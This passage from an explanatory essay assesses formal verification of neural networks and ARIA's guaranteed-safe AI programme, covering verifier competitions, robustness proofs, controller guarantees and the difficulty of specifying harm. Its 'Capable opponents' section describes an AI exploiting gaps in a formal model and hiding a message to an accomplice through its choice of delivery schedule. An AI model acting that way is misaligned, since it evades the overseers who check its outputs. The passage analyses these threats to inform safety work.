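h2 = ReLU(-x)
y  = h1 + h2
```

Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and someone wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Interval analysis gives [0, 1] for both `h1` and `h2`, so it gives [0, 2] for y and raises a false alarm, because it doesn't account for the fact that `h1` and `h2` are never positive together. Splitting the problem at x = 0 fixes this. `h1` is 0 when x is negative and `h2` is 0 when x is positive, so y lies in [0, 1] in both cases.

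Each neuron that could be on or off may double the number of cases to check, so 300 such neurons could produce 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. In 2017 Guy Katz, David Dill and three colleagues published Reluplex, an SMT solver that splits a neuron into two cases only when it cannot settle the question otherwise.

"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" reports tests on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons, five inputs describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, and five outputs, one for each possible piece of advice. One property checked was that the network never advises that no turn is needed when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching. Some of the original checks took seconds, others took days, and some never finished.

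A year later, Timon Gehr and five colleagues published AI2, which applied the Cousots' abstract interpretation to neural networks. Tools of this kind pass a whole set of inputs through the network at once, using intervals or more precise shapes, instead of splitting cases. According to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), these methods can make "stupid mistakes" by including too many impossible values, but they work well in practice. The best current tools combine the two approaches by calculating bounds quickly on graphics processors and splitting cases where the bounds are too loose.

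Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main competition, or 94 per cent, either by proving the property or by finding an input that broke it. This result does not show how well the tools would do on a new network, because participants voted on which problems to include and could tune their tools for them. The ACAS Xu problems now have a time limit of 116 seconds each. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, compared with about 13,000 for an ACAS Xu network and many billions for large language models.

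### What the network proofs leave out

Most of the image problems involve proving robustness, meaning that small changes to a picture never change its label. Robustness is a convenient partial guarantee because it can be stated without defining what a dog looks like. But each proof covers only one picture and small changes to it, whereas the theorems about crashes in software libraries covered every input up to a set size.

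Developers can train a network to make its robustness easier to prove, much as EverParse3D generates code in a form that suits proof, but the network becomes less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks that sort small pictures into ten classes. One network was trained to withstand changes of up to 2 in each pixel's brightness values, which range from 0 to 255. It correctly labelled 83.5 per cent of unaltered test pictures, and for 66.0 per cent of the pictures the verifier proved that the label would stay correct under every such change. When the network had to withstand changes of up to 8, the figures fell to 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

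The verifiers also make mistakes. The organisers recorded incorrect or unsupported results from eight of the 13 tools, including one from the winner and 94 from the fourth-placed tool. Tools do not yet have to supply a proof that a separate program can check, as Lean and Rocq do, when they report that a property holds. A false "proved" may therefore go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. The organisers plan to require checkable proofs in the longer term.

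A mismatch like the one in binary search also occurs in neural network verification. Many verifiers reason about real numbers, while computers round each result to a fixed number of digits. An input that was proved safe can therefore fall on the wrong side of a limit when the network runs, and the answer may depend on the order in which the processor adds the numbers. Researchers can avoid the mismatch by verifying the network's actual code, including the rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general software verifiers on this task. The verifiers solved fewer than 10 per cent of the problems about whole networks, and networks of 64 to 512 neurons were at the limit of what they could handle.

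### Controllers and their surroundings

The useful guarantee for a controller covers what happens over time. Suppose a neural network controls a heater, and x is the difference between the room's temperature and the target. At each step the network changes the temperature by −0.5x, with an error that a verifier has proved to be at most 0.1 degrees. Draughts and sunshine add or subtract up to 0.2 degrees. If x starts between −1 and 1, then after one step the temperature is at most 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.8 degrees from the target. Every step therefore keeps the temperature within 1 degree of the target if it started there, so it stays within that range for ever. Hoare's loop invariant uses the same reasoning.

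If opening a window raises the disturbance to 0.7, the difference can reach 1.3. The proof is still valid for the room it models, but the model no longer matches the real room. Astrée's proofs for Airbus had the same limitation.

The 2026 competition included problems of this kind, with systems described by two to six variables. Engineers already know how to write down the behaviour of many such systems, and can often state in a sentence what must not happen, so the record offers some support for guarantees about narrow controllers. The A340's software was also narrow and restricted, and errors in it could have had serious consequences. But Astrée's developers spent two years fitting the tool to a stable family of programs and a committed customer, Airbus. Most neural controllers do not yet have a comparable customer.

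### Why "no harm" is harder than "no crash"

A tool can generate the theorem "this program never crashes" for almost any program, but "this AI system never does harm" needs a new definition of harm for every setting. For example, an AI agent might send ordinary-looking requests to an internet server and trigger a flaw that nobody knew about. Proving that it could never do this would require a description of every server it might contact, including the unknown flaws.

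Even for a modest language task, a proof may cover only part of the system and some of its possible inputs. Ladner and colleagues describe a test problem in which the task is to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, so that the chatbot can answer honestly. A language model turns each question into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network classifies the list. The researchers generated rewordings of a question and drew the smallest 30-dimensional box that contained all the resulting lists. A verifier can then try to prove that the small network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a user may word the question in a way that puts its list outside the box.

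Advocates of guaranteed-safe AI mostly accept that chatbots are a poor application. For other systems, they suggest proving something narrower than "no harm", such as that a DNA synthesiser makes only sequences from an approved list. This is a good specification for a machine because biologists decide what is dangerous, and the proof only has to show that the machine keeps to the list. It suits a laboratory that orders familiar sequences, but a researcher who needs a new one still faces the original difficulty of persuading somebody that it is harmless.

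Another suggestion is to err on the side of caution, as interval analysis does. A model could reject any sequence whose proteins might let a virus enter human cells, which would avoid having to predict the virus's effects on a whole human body, something nobody can simulate. This would also reject some useful gene therapies. Astrée's developers could remove its false alarms because they knew enough about flight control to add the missing facts. Biologists understand the human body less completely, so they could not remove false alarms as reliably. The rule could also miss dangers that do not involve a virus, such as toxins.

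### When the model is only approximate

Ammann wants ARIA's models to express two kinds of uncertainty. Sometimes an engineer knows the probability of an event, and sometimes only that a quantity will stay below some limit, not how likely each value is. A model can include both and still support a proof. But if it allows for too much uncertainty, no useful plan will pass verification, and if it allows for too little, the proof may not apply to the real world. Critics doubt that a usable middle ground exists for the most dangerous uses of AI. Decades of measurements can help engineers find one for a power grid, but there are no similar data for a large population talking to a new kind of AI system.

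Small errors also compound quickly in the formula Dalrymple and colleagues used. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of error at each step, the guaranteed chance of safety falls from about 90 per cent over a hundred steps to below 0.01 per cent over ten thousand. Keeping it at 90 per cent over ten thousand steps would require an error rate of about one in a hundred thousand.

Guarantees that cover only a short period can help. The system only has to show, repeatedly, that a backup controller could still recover after the next few steps. This works well for an aircraft or a power station that can return to a safe state, but not for actions that nobody can undo, such as publishing instructions for a weapon.

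People's difficulty in describing harm and its causes is a much more serious obstacle to provable AI safety than the theoretical limit that some writers think rules out a complete solution. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) argues that no fixed verifier can certify every acceptable action once actions become complex enough. Its theorem shows only that, beyond a certain point, a verifier cannot prove both that an action is acceptable and that the action has no short description. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that proving the second part alone is impossible beyond some point. Certifying an action doesn't require that second proof, since a simple program can confirm that every speed in a car's log is below 50, however complicated the log is.

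### Capable opponents and false comfort

A very capable system might look for whatever the formal model leaves out. Attackers have already broken into verified systems by exploiting the hardware, and in 2026 an AI-assisted exploit caused two Lean kernels to accept a false theorem.

An AI system could also cause trouble while obeying the specification exactly. Suppose 1,024 delivery schedules all meet the requirements. The system can use its choice among them to send a hidden ten-bit message to an accomplice who sees the schedule. The seL4 researchers had a similar problem with secrecy and removed the free choices from their specification. A gatekeeper could demand a proof that only one answer is acceptable, so that the system could choose only whether to answer or refuse. Writing a specification that strict would be very hard for most practical tasks.

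Partial guarantees can limit damage, even against a strong opponent. In the HACMS test, attackers who already controlled part of the helicopter's software could not reach the rest. A verified barrier around an AI system removes some of its options and may force it to use ones that people are watching. That is a good reason to build the barrier, but not to give the system more freedom than people would have allowed without the barrier.

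In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a developer of the testing tool Hypothesis, supported formal verification as part of a mixed approach but worried about overconfidence, objecting that many papers "substantially over-claim". Dalrymple and colleagues also recommended a mixed approach, so the two sides disagree more about what to promise than about what to fund. Critics add that advocates tend to stress powerful general AI when explaining why guarantees matter, but well-understood closed systems when explaining why they are feasible. ARIA's move to cybersecurity makes the promise more modest, as its Safeguarded AI programme now mainly uses AI to safeguard other things.

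Even a correct proof may give false reassurance if the system in use differs from the one it describes. Ammann points out that outsiders need a reason to believe the two match. A regulator who reads a proof about a data centre cannot tell from it whether the building contains the chips it describes. Tamper-resistant hardware and inspections could help, but they require institutions as well as mathematics.

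### How much time is left

The long lags of formal methods matter more for some payoffs than for others. Researchers have been developing proof assistants since the 1970s, and engineers can use them now. Neural network verification is newer. If it took as long as the ideas in the earlier table, it would reach first industrial use around 2030 and routine use around 2043, counting from Reluplex in 2017. The full framework would reach those stages around 2037 and 2050, counting from the 2024 paper.

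These dates are too crude to use as forecasts, especially now that AI speeds up tool-building. But Ammann asks whether it is safe to assume that the most advanced models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030", which suggests that the programme may have only a few years. Its funding ends sooner, at the end of 2027, and Ammann expects the most important applications to come after that, from other people. The general framework would therefore have to progress far faster than most of the earlier cases did, even though nobody yet knows how to write most of the specifications.

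Agreement between countries could have shortened the wait by creating demand. Aircraft manufacturers had a reason to use sound analysis once their certification rules gave credit for it. Without similar rules for AI, a company that accepts the delay a gatekeeper adds may lose customers to one that does not.

### Would AI companies build the tools anyway?

The benefits with the best precedents are also the ones that least need safety funding. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already used AI to verify important software, several start-ups sell similar services, and Kleppmann expects the practice to become mainstream. Researchers using Claude Code took two months to write Vibecheck, which came second in the neural network competition. It scored 97 per cent of the winner's points in the main competition, with no incorrect results recorded. If two months of AI-assisted work can produce a tool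 that good, a safety funder gains little by paying for another one.

Dalrymple hopes that AI companies will train their models on ARIA's tools, because a trusted kernel is harder to trick than a set of tests. That could make verified software much cheaper. It could also make the models better at reasoning in general, so money intended for safety would help speed up AI. Since the companies already train their models with Lean, ARIA's contribution to either effect may be small.

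Public money can do more where the benefits would go to people other than the company paying for the work. ARIA's tools will be open source or freely licensed by default. It also plans work on ways for people to review the specifications that AI systems write, and for organisations that don't trust each other to exchange proofs without revealing secrets. An AI company can verify its own servers without any of this, as Amazon verified its authorisation engine, but it has much less reason to pay for tools that would let a regulator or a competitor check its claims.
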